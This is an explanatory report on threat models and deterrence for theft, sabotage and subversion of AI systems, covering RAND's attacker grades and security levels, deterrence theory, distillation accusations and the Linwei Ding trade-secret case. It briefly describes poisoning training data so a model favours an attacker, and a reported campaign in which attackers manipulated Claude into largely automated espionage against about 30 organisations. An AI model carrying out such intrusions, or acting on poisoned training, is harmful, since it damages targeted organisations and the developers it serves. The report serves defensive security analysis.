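# Deterrence and threat models for theft, sabotage and subversion of AI systems

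## What is attacked and what deterrence means

A threat model describes who might attack something, why, by what means and to what effect. Deterrence discourages potential attackers by giving them reason to expect that an attack will fail or do them more harm than good. Armies, police forces and software engineers used both ideas long before large AI models existed. The ideas now matter to advanced AI developers, data centre operators and governments because an AI system is expensive to build, cheap to copy, and dependent on buildings, electricity and people that an attacker can reach.

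Nobody can defend all of that against every attacker, so defenders have to decide which attackers to defend against and which of those might be deterred from trying.

### What there is to attack

The best-known target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, treats them as a developer's most valuable asset because they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. A thief who obtains the weights can run the model at once, or retrain it for his own purposes, without needing a research programme.

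Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, are harder to picture and guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to cover them. Some insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences and can be found on developers' drives, in documents and chat, and in people's heads. Experts at the study's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, on which modern language models are based, could leak through casual conversation at a party.

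Such ideas are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain each year. Unlike the stolen weights of a single model, a stolen technique improves every model the thief trains afterwards. The study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Stealing this technique before publication would not have given a thief a model, but it would have let him make his own models much more useful if he had the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A thief without these can do little with a training technique except sell it.

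Training data is the material a model learns from. An attacker may want to copy it, or to alter it and so change what the model learns. Chips and the data centres that house them supply the computing power. Data centres stop without electricity, so saboteurs may target grid connections, substations and backup generators, even though these hold nothing a spy would want.

Staff probably belong near the top of any list of targets, though most lists put them last. They carry insights in their memories and hold the credentials to nearly everything else. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence operations, and the exploitation of weaknesses in the defender's personnel and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. These ratings are the judgement of 20 people and don't measure how often such attacks succeed, but they suggest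 that a threat model that covers only computers would miss a good deal.

### Theft, sabotage and subversion

Security engineers usually classify harm by what the defender loses: confidentiality (only authorised people can see something), integrity (nobody has improperly altered it) or availability (it works when its users need it). The terms theft, sabotage and subversion classify attacks by what the attacker is doing, and the two sets of terms correspond fairly well.

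**Theft** is taking weights, insights, data or a model's abilities without permission. An engineer who copies a training recipe to a private drive before joining a competitor has breached confidentiality. A rival can sometimes copy a model's abilities without accessing its files, by training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

**Sabotage** is destroying, disabling or degrading AI systems, the sites they run on or the work of building them. An arsonist who burns down the substation that powers a data centre attacks availability.

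**Subversion** means secretly making a model, or a person who runs it, serve the attacker's ends. For example, an attacker damages a model's integrity by adding doctored examples to its training data so that the finished model quietly favours the attacker's interests.

The correspondence is imperfect. An attacker who tampers with a training run to make the model worse is a saboteur, but he harms integrity first. A bribed administrator is a case of subversion but may go on to commit theft. The correspondence still helps in reading other frameworks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for instance, focus on loss of confidentiality and discuss integrity and availability only where they affect it. A developer who adopted only their scheme would have a plan for espionage but none for destructive attacks such as arson.

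### What belongs in a threat model

A usable threat model includes an asset, an attacker, a motive, the means and the consequence. For example, a criminal group (attacker) that wants money (motive) might bribe a contractor (means) to copy an AI model's weights (asset), and the buyer might then remove the model's safety training (consequence). If the attacker is a foreign intelligence service instead, almost every other part of the threat model changes, and so do the defences worth paying for.

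Software engineers have long practised threat modelling. SAFECode (2017), an industry body for secure software, describes identifying likely threats and their probable consequences as the way to choose suitable defences, and adds that some methods also rate likelihood and impact to rank those defences. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft for the American standards agency NIST, classes threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence. A later NIST exercise on genomic data works through four questions: "What are we working on?", "What could go wrong?", "What are we going to do about it?" and "Did we do a good job?"

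None of the four covers who the attacker is. That omission does little harm when the concern is a software flaw that anyone could exploit, but deterrence depends on knowing the attacker, because one can deter only a person or an organisation.

A threat model needs more than a list of vulnerabilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 ways of getting at algorithmic insights, in nine categories, but deliberately leave open how much the theft of a given insight would matter and which adversary the organisation has to fear. Under their framework, a developer will probably need certain measures if it wants to protect a particular insight against an attacker of a particular strength. A threat model has to establish which insights need protection and against whom, because a small start-up and a national laboratory may have the same vulnerability but quite different reasons to worry about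 it.

### Denial and punishment

The vocabulary of deterrence comes from the Cold War. Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence by denial and punishment* (1959) set out the distinction between denial and punishment that most later writers use, and his *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) tried to combine deterrence and defence in one theory. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* quotes a passage in which Snyder says that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage.

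Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment does so by threatening to harm the attacker afterwards. In Schaub (2009), both affect the same decision. The adversary compares what he expects from defiance and from compliance, and the deterrer has to make defiance the worse option. Denial reduces the benefit he can expect from defiance, and punishment increases the harm. A developer that keeps its model weights on machines that cannot send out large files is practising denial, provided that would-be thieves know or suspect this. A government that promises indictments and sanctions is relying on punishment.

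Yamashita, drawing on Snyder, compares deterrence by punishment with deterrence by denial. Threatened punishment is severe, but it is generally unlikely to follow, and the attacker has trouble estimating the damage. Denial imposes smaller losses on the attacker, but far more reliably, and he can estimate them beforehand. The reason given for the low chance of punishment comes from nuclear deterrence, where a state hesitates to retaliate when the other side can retaliate in turn. This reason applies only partly to the theft of a file, where the victim may hesitate simply because it does not know whom to punish.

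Snyder conceded that the line between denial and punishment is not absolutely sharp. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* argues that costs matter in denial too, and proposes sorting strategies by whether the threatened means are offensive and whether the deterrer would use them before or after the unwanted act. The objection is fair, since intruders who spend a year on a failed break-in have lost a great deal even though nobody has punished them. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argues that even resistance that cannot hold may deter if the attacker would lose too much in winning. He credits the fifteenth-century Swiss with a reputation for such resistance, earned partly by how they lost battles. The old distinction is still useful in practice, because denial is mostly up to whoever runs the system and severe punishment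 is mostly up to states.

### Deterring an attacker and stopping one

The same wall can both stop attackers and deter them, so the two functions are easy to confuse. Schelling distinguishes them in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the book, using the example of a jail. A jail meant to prevent crime by locking criminals up succeeds when it holds many prisoners, while one meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds when it holds few.

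By that test, if the security team blocks an attempted break-in, defence has succeeded but deterrence has failed, because the attacker still tried. A year with no detected attempts is harder to interpret. Perhaps the defences deterred attackers, nobody was interested, or somebody got in unnoticed.

A defence can deter attackers only if they know about it, though a secret defence can still stop them. A review of studies of rule-breaking by the research firm NSI (2024) reports that the perceived risk of being caught influences behaviour most, and that it often differs widely from the actual risk. A developer therefore has some reason to advertise its security and some reason to keep the details secret, and no formula determines the right balance. Some attacks also cannot be deterred once they are under way. Schelling remarks that a threat of damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle,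 and the same is true of a self-spreading malicious program after its release, although its makers may have been deterrable before then.

When deterrence fails, the defender's chance of still changing the attacker's mind depends on the kind of attack. Schelling points out that resistance may still dissuade an aggressor who advances slowly, but it is too late once an attack is complete and cannot be undone. A long campaign of sabotage against building sites is a slow advance. Copying a set of weights is quick and irreversible, since the thief cannot credibly give them back, and a reprisal can only make the next theft less attractive.

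### What a threat needs in order to work

A threat has to be communicated in a way its target understands. Schelling writes that the deterrer needs to know what the adversary values and fears, and that the adversary needs to know which behaviour will bring the harm and which will prevent it. A warning against "serious" attacks on AI companies communicates this poorly because adversaries have to guess which attacks count as serious.

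The threat must also be credible, and vague lines undermine credibility. Schelling gives the example of a child told not to go in the water, who puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Network intruders can proceed in much the same way, stealing a password one month and quietly looking around the next, with each step too small to trigger the promised response. *The Art of Commitment* offers one remedy, which is to build a reputation for sometimes reacting when one doesn't have to, so that adversaries are less tempted to exploit gaps in a commitment.

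The third requirement, which people forget, is that the adversary must believe he will be spared if he complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the unspoken promise "And if you stop I won't", and both halves have to be believable. An adversary who expects the blow whatever he does has no reason to hold back, and if he thinks it is coming soon he has a reason to strike first. Defense Priorities (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, compares him to someone who expects to be shot regardless and so makes a desperate grab for the gun. Schelling's vague threats of anger worked on one of his children until another observed that "Daddy's mad already." The threat of ruin likewise can't deter an employee from leaking his company's secrets if he believes the company will ruin him either way.

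Deterring an attack is easier than stopping one that has begun, so an intelligence service already inside a developer's network is a harder problem than one still considering whether to break in. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an adversary do something rather than refrain, and he noted that making an adversary stop what he is already doing is much the same. A deterrer can draw a line and wait, but someone trying to stop an attack usually has to act first and set a deadline for the other side to comply.

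### Displacement and motive

Displacement occurs when an attacker moves to another target or method because the first has become harder. Swan's book review *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* explains denial using car security, where cameras and anti-theft devices make thieves more likely to turn to easier targets. The car's owner benefits, but theft on the street may not fall. The easier target may also belong to the same company, as when strong protection for the weights leads a spy to target the researchers instead.

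An instrumental attacker wants what the attack will bring about, such as a model to sell or a delay to a rival. An expressive attacker gains from carrying out the attack or from being seen to do so. Schelling's account of coercion is written for the instrumental kind. He treats "sport or revenge" as exceptions, and says there is no room for a bargain where one side's greatest delight is the other's pain. An expressive attacker may get much of what he wanted from a failed attempt and the trial that follows, whereas an instrumental attacker gets nothing from failure.

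### The order of work

The defender starts a threat model by assessing what each kind of attacker could do. RAND's five grades, which run from amateurs to the top-priority operations of leading states, offer a common scale. The defender then considers intent, since many who could attack have no wish to. For those who might, the defender estimates what the attacker would expect to gain and lose, and how he would judge his chances, then chooses the mix of denial, punishment and assurance most likely to dissuade him. Some attackers will not be deterred, so the defender also needs ways to stop an attack or limit the damage. It makes sense to divide the budget only after this analysis, because money spent on trying to deter these attackers leaves less for stopping attacks or limiting damage.

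## Grading attackers by what they can do

The common scale for grading attackers, called operational capacity (OC), comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. When RAND wrote the report, AI companies had begun to publish policies promising stronger security for more capable models. These policies often named the sort of attacker a model should withstand, but did not yet specify which measures would be enough. RAND paired its scale of attackers with a matching scale of defences so that a developer and a government official could discuss both in the same terms.

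### RAND's five grades

The grades apply to individual operations, so the same organisation can fall under more than one. A capable hacking group counts as OC2 when it sends out untargeted attacks, and as OC3 when ten of its members spend months on one company. A leading intelligence service's routine work is OC4, and its few highest-priority operations are OC5.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
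|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
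| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the state's power to intercept communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

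The grades are unevenly spaced thresholds along a continuum. If a grade's name and definition conflict, the definition applies. The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5.

The budget covers only the operation itself, so it understates what states spend. A state that has already built its tools and found software flaws to exploit can use them again at little extra cost, while other attackers have to find or buy their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the price of a single zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its vendor, at between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so even the cheapest would use up an entire OC2 budget.

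### How experts judged feasibility

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories ranging from running unauthorised code and stealing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

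The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They asked the experts for estimates, showed them the provisional results and then discussed those results with them in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so each score is a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average.

A score of 1 means that one operation at that grade has up to a 20 percent chance of carrying out the attack. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. These are some of the scores:

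| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting one's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The imagined victim is an average technology company with only basic security. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. A 4 for bribery therefore doesn't mean that a criminal group has a 60 to 80 percent chance of stealing a model.

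A score of 1 does not mean that an attack is impossible, either. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Repeated attempts matter most with states, since RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

The experts agreed far more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so the scores are least certain for states, the attackers that governments worry about most. The experts also agreed more about hacking than about spies, break-ins and supply chains.

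### Five levels of defence

Each grade has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, but the definitions express less confidence towards the top. RAND (2024) defines an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates or insiders, and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as regular software updates and multifactor authentication. At SL2 the developer keeps the weights only on servers and has outsiders review its security. The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to such a system. SL3 addresses them by cutting the number of people with access and requiring everyone to use the weights through software that hinders copying. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave. At SL5 the developer keeps the weights on a completely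 isolated network except when the model is in production use. The developer needs two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that it would probably require help from the national security community.

The researchers placed each measure according to the lowest grade at which the attack it stops scored above 1. As a result, a system built to SL3 may lack specific defences against attacks that an OC3 group could still carry out successfully up to one time in five. RAND's table of scores contains nine vectors that stay at 1 through OC3 and rise above it later, though the text gives the number as eight. One of them is getting the attacker's own candidate hired. The researchers also adjusted the levels to provide overlapping layers of defence, which should narrow the gap, but a criminal group might still place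 someone on the staff of a company at SL3.

Experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore better treated as informed proposals than as tested standards.

### Extending the scale to ideas

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's security levels for weights to algorithmic insights. Their insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, keep the same attacker grades and add new defences. A developer may reasonably choose a different level for each asset, for instance level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

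Of the 44 vectors, 38 come from the earlier framework. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, coaxing information from a researcher in conversation, and risks from former employees.

Twenty experts took part in the study in May 2025, ten at a workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely. The researchers interviewed eight experts at greater length. Security engineers and security leaders were the largest groups, with four each. Three experts specialised in human intelligence attacks and one in AI research. The researchers compared the experts' views of how capable each grade of attacker was and how strong the defences were, then used the gap to tighten or loosen the levels.

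These experts gave human intelligence operations high ratings at every grade, which seems inconsistent with RAND's 2024 scores of 1 for bribery and extortion at both OC1 and OC2.

The asset is part of the explanation, because an amateur would struggle to bribe an engineer into copying terabytes of weights but might get a talkative one to describe a training method at a conference. The experts also thought that every grade of attacker could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender has been careless, so the attacker's skill matters less.

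The rest of the difference may come from the scoring. In describing its methods, the study says that experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers converted to a five-point scale, but another chapter describes ratings from 1 to 5. If the answers were yes or no, a high score means that most experts thought an attack possible, whereas RAND's 2024 scores estimate how often one would succeed. Comparing the numbers directly would be unwise. The finding about carelessness still holds, so a developer can't justify leaving passwords exposed on the grounds that its likely attackers are poor.

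### Grading a criminal group with someone inside

Suppose four criminals have $50,000 and three months to steal a model's weights and sell them. They are well above OC2, a single hacker with $10,000, and far below OC3, ten professionals with $1 million. As outsiders, they have to get into the network, obtain credentials, extend their access, reach the weights and copy them out, and they may fail at any step.

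Now suppose they spend $20,000 of that on bribing an employee, and the bribe works. Their grade rises even though they have less money. RAND's definitions of OC1, OC2 and the external groups in OC3 all apply to attackers who start with no access to the organisation, so this group no longer fits them. It belongs with the insiders, whom RAND places in OC3 despite their much smaller resources because they can already reach sensitive systems. The score for bribery no longer matters either, because it only estimated whether a bribe would work.

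In an invented example, the group faces three obstacles and has an even chance of getting past each, so it would succeed about one time in eight. If the bribed employee removes two of them, it would succeed one time in two. The same $20,000 spent on hacking would have bought a single zero-day from near the bottom of the market.

A grader then has to ask which employee is involved. Someone in accounts may offer little more than access to the building, while a senior researcher may have daily access to the model. The grader should record which systems the employee can reach, whether he can copy the weights or only use them, and whether he needs a colleague's approval.

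An SL2 system could fail against criminals with an accomplice inside, even if everything in it worked as intended, because its designers did not plan for insiders. An SL3 system may require two people to authorise a sensitive action, so the criminals would need a second accomplice and would have fewer people to choose from. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

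If the criminals want an insight instead, the employee may be able to memorise it, and controls on copying files won't stop him. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation, which limits how much any one person knows. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so even a spy on the staff should be able to access only one area of research.

This example also shows that the OC3 column describes an unusual attacker, one with a syndicate's hacking skill and an employee's access. Few real attackers have both, though a skilled criminal group that has bribed an employee does. RAND put syndicates and insiders in one grade because defending against either costs about the same, then scored each attack according to whichever of them would be better at it. A developer worried only about disgruntled staff may not need all of the SL3 measures.

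### How AI lowers the cost of a grade

RAND grades attackers partly by how many people they have and how many weeks they spend, and AI can reduce the need for both. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a campaign the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers manipulated Claude into spying on about 30 organisations with little human involvement, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). A trade press article, SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), reports that 80 to 90 percent of the intrusion was automated, from scouting the targets to gathering data for removal. It also reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence".

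If that share were a share of working time, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions. The real gain is probably smaller, because the work left to humans may well be the hardest and slowest part. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) also reports that the attackers in the campaign breached only a small number of organisations.

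The case is good evidence that AI can save a capable attacker labour, but much weaker evidence that it can turn an amateur into an OC3 attacker, because a state-sponsored group presumably already knew how to choose targets and use the results. The public account also rests largely on an investigation by Anthropic, which had the best view of how the attackers used its model but also had a stake in the findings.

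The attackers depended on a commercial service whose owner could watch them and cut them off. A group with stolen weights could run the model on its own machines without anybody watching. One successful theft could therefore make the thief, or whoever buys the model, more capable in later attacks. A threat model that gives the buyer the same grade before and after the sale would not account for this.

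The cost of an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, even if nobody steals it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) attributes this to better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge. In its economic model, actors compare what a capability is worth to them with what it costs to acquire, so more of them want it as the price falls. If the capability is useful for hacking, an OC2 attacker's $10,000 will buy more each year, although the definition of OC2 stays the same.

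### Where the grading goes wrong

RAND's scores from 2024 are a poor guide to attackers in 2026. RAND presented them as estimates of feasibility at the time and marked seven attack vectors as liable to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that its evaluations showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months. At that pace, capabilities would have doubled more than four times between RAND's publication in mid-2024 and the autumn of 2026. A doubled test result doesn't double an attacker's chance of breaking in, so experts need to score the attacks again rather than multiply the old scores. A threat model should give the date of any score it uses.

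The scores may also be too low because researchers can score only the attacks they know about, and the best attackers hide theirs well. An earlier RAND study, cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, found that zero-days stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after an exploit developer first found them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public.

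Another mistake is to apply the scale unchanged to sabotage. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, so its score of 1 for an armed break-in at OC1 to OC3 applies to attackers trying to get closer to the weights. An arsonist who wants to stop a data centre may only need to burn the substation outside the fence. Three of the five OC definitions grade attackers by their skill in information security, which he doesn't need. A developer that used OC grades would rank him lowest and might plan for him last.

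Digital sabotage can also require little skill. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind SamSam, a ransomware program that locked victims out of their own data, attacked systems through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012. They had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018, according to RAND. Other sabotage is much harder. Someone who wants to degrade a model by quietly altering its training run may need as much access as a thief, while someone attacking the power supply may need only a vehicle and knowledge of which electrical transformer would take longest to replace. Graders therefore have to assess sabotage separately from theft, based on what each attack requires.

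The scores also reflect an assumption about what attackers are willing to do. RAND asked whether an attacker who needed a given method to steal weights would use it, given the costs and risks. Someone who doesn't mind going to prison would accept risks that a professional criminal wouldn't, so the low scores for physical attacks may understate what that person would try.

The scores estimate how well an operation would go if somebody launched it, not how likely anyone is to launch it, though the two are easily confused. American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to leaked documents that RAND cites. Even an agency with that much capacity has to choose its targets, and a small company with an unremarkable model is unlikely to be among them. A company that prepares for OC5 merely because OC5 exists could spend all its money on isolated networks and leave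 basic weaknesses, such as reused passwords, unfixed. A threat model should therefore list the grade under means and support the entry for motive with separate evidence.

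## Judging who is likely to steal

To judge who is likely to steal from an AI developer, the defender has to consider what each kind of thief wants and whether they could get it more easily another way. A company that can hire a rival's engineers has less need to break into the rival's network.

The public record helps in judging who is likely to steal, although little of it has been tested in court. Most known cases rest on claims by the victim or the victim's government.

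### Rival firms

A rival wants a better model for less money. Stolen weights would provide one immediately, but selling a service built on them would be risky because the owner might recognise its own model. Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is safer and requires only a way to put questions to the other model. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model without permission is disputed.

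On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of distillation attacks on Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Further accusations followed in June and September. The figures below are all Anthropic's own claims.

| Accused firm | Period | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
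|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |

The Alibaba figures come from a letter to two US senators. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) describes the letter, which put the number of fake accounts at 25,000. On those figures, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or 26 a day, which is no more than a busy customer might make. Usage may have varied a lot between accounts, but the average shows why a developer would struggle to catch distillation by looking at accounts one at a time. Anthropic says it looks for near-identical requests arriving tens of thousands of times across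 hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic said it had identified the three firms in February with "high confidence", using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also reported that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, whereas ordinary customers rarely move together like that. But outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. The resellers who supplied access also mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so the counts must involve some judgement.

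OpenAI also told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). On 8 September, three US agencies issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these firms had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

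Later that month, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly passing its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as its own. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* cites nearly 300,000 requests in one instance and 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot declined to comment, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi, accused of similar practices, did not respond to a request for comment outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis". The Chinese Embassy in Washington had earlier called a similar White House claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reports.

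It is harder to show how much the accused firms gained. Anthropic claims that their progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but a count of exchanges can't establish that. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that a White House official accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5, and that the administration claimed Moonshot had used the results in its own model. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, said the evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. None of the distillation claims appears to have led to a court judgment.

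### Departing employees

Departing employees usually want a better job or a company of their own. Insights are more useful to them than model weights, because a new employer can use insights without running anything that belongs to the old one. Employees can lawfully take their general skills with them, so legal cases tend to depend on the documents they copied.

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding's. Ding was a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* summarises the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account. The documents described the chips, networking hardware and software that turn thousands of processors into one machine for training large AI models. The department does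 not list any model's weights among the stolen secrets. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the documents to his own computer.

By then he had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and had founded another, Zhisuan. In November 2023 he circulated a Zhisuan document that claimed experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors also said that while he was in China promoting the company, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

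In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August, the judge threw out the espionage counts, which required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

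MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction and the Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated.

Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The verdict establishes theft, subject to appeal, but not that anyone built anything with the documents. The State Department went further in October 2026. It imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, three linked companies and the start-up incubator that had funded Zhisuan, and said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft. That was an executive decision rather than a court's finding. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI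 achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

Civil suits between AI firms are less conclusive. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI was hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI called the suit harassment and said it had no interest in other labs' secrets. In February 2026, a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had not alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it. An employee may take files to impress a new employer that never asked for them, so the threat model should list the employee and the rival separately.

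### States

An intelligence service might want the weights of a leading model to use privately for hacking or analysis. A government with an AI industry to support might prefer insights to pass to its companies. Instead of stealing either, it can recruit researchers, use openly published models, or leave distillation to domestic firms and deny any part in it. The case for stealing weights is strongest when a closed model can do something important that no open model can.

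The public evidence of state involvement is weaker than many official statements suggest. After Ding's conviction, an FBI assistant director said that Ding had stolen secrets "on behalf of China's government". In August, the judge found insufficient evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit that government. The dates probably mattered a good deal, because Ding didn't apply to a government-sponsored talent programme until late 2023, months after the uploads. In that application, he offered to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. After the ruling, the case is evidence of a man trying to start a company, though the ruling doesn't show that the Chinese government had no interest in the documents.

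Official claims about distillation vary in strength. Kundu reports that Anthropic's June letter alleged Chinese government complicity. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the three US agencies said only that the firms had acted "likely with Chinese government" awareness. A government that knows about a company's conduct may have ordered it, welcomed it or ignored it.

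One detail from Anthropic's September report is evidence against close state direction of the operation. One of the customer questions that Moonshot allegedly passed to Claude came from a user whom Anthropic judged to be probably affiliated with the Chinese military. The question concerned a person tracked across hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. If Anthropic's account is right, a security service running the operation would hardly have wanted that material sent to an American company, though a business trying to improve its product might not have noticed it.

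No government appears to have been publicly caught stealing a leading model's weights. This is weak reassurance, because RAND's experts said such operations rarely come to light.

### Criminals

Criminals want money, and model weights are harder to sell than customer data or passwords, which have established markets. The buyer needs expensive hardware to run a large model and has to trust that the files are genuine. Every approach to a potential buyer also gives the police another chance to find the seller.

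There is also a market for access to models. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service and reselling the access. In February 2026, Anthropic described a larger trade in which commercial resellers supplied access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 accounts at once. There may also be a market for a model's answers. Free Press Journal reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese firm SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from outside data vendors. If so, a seller can make money from a model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

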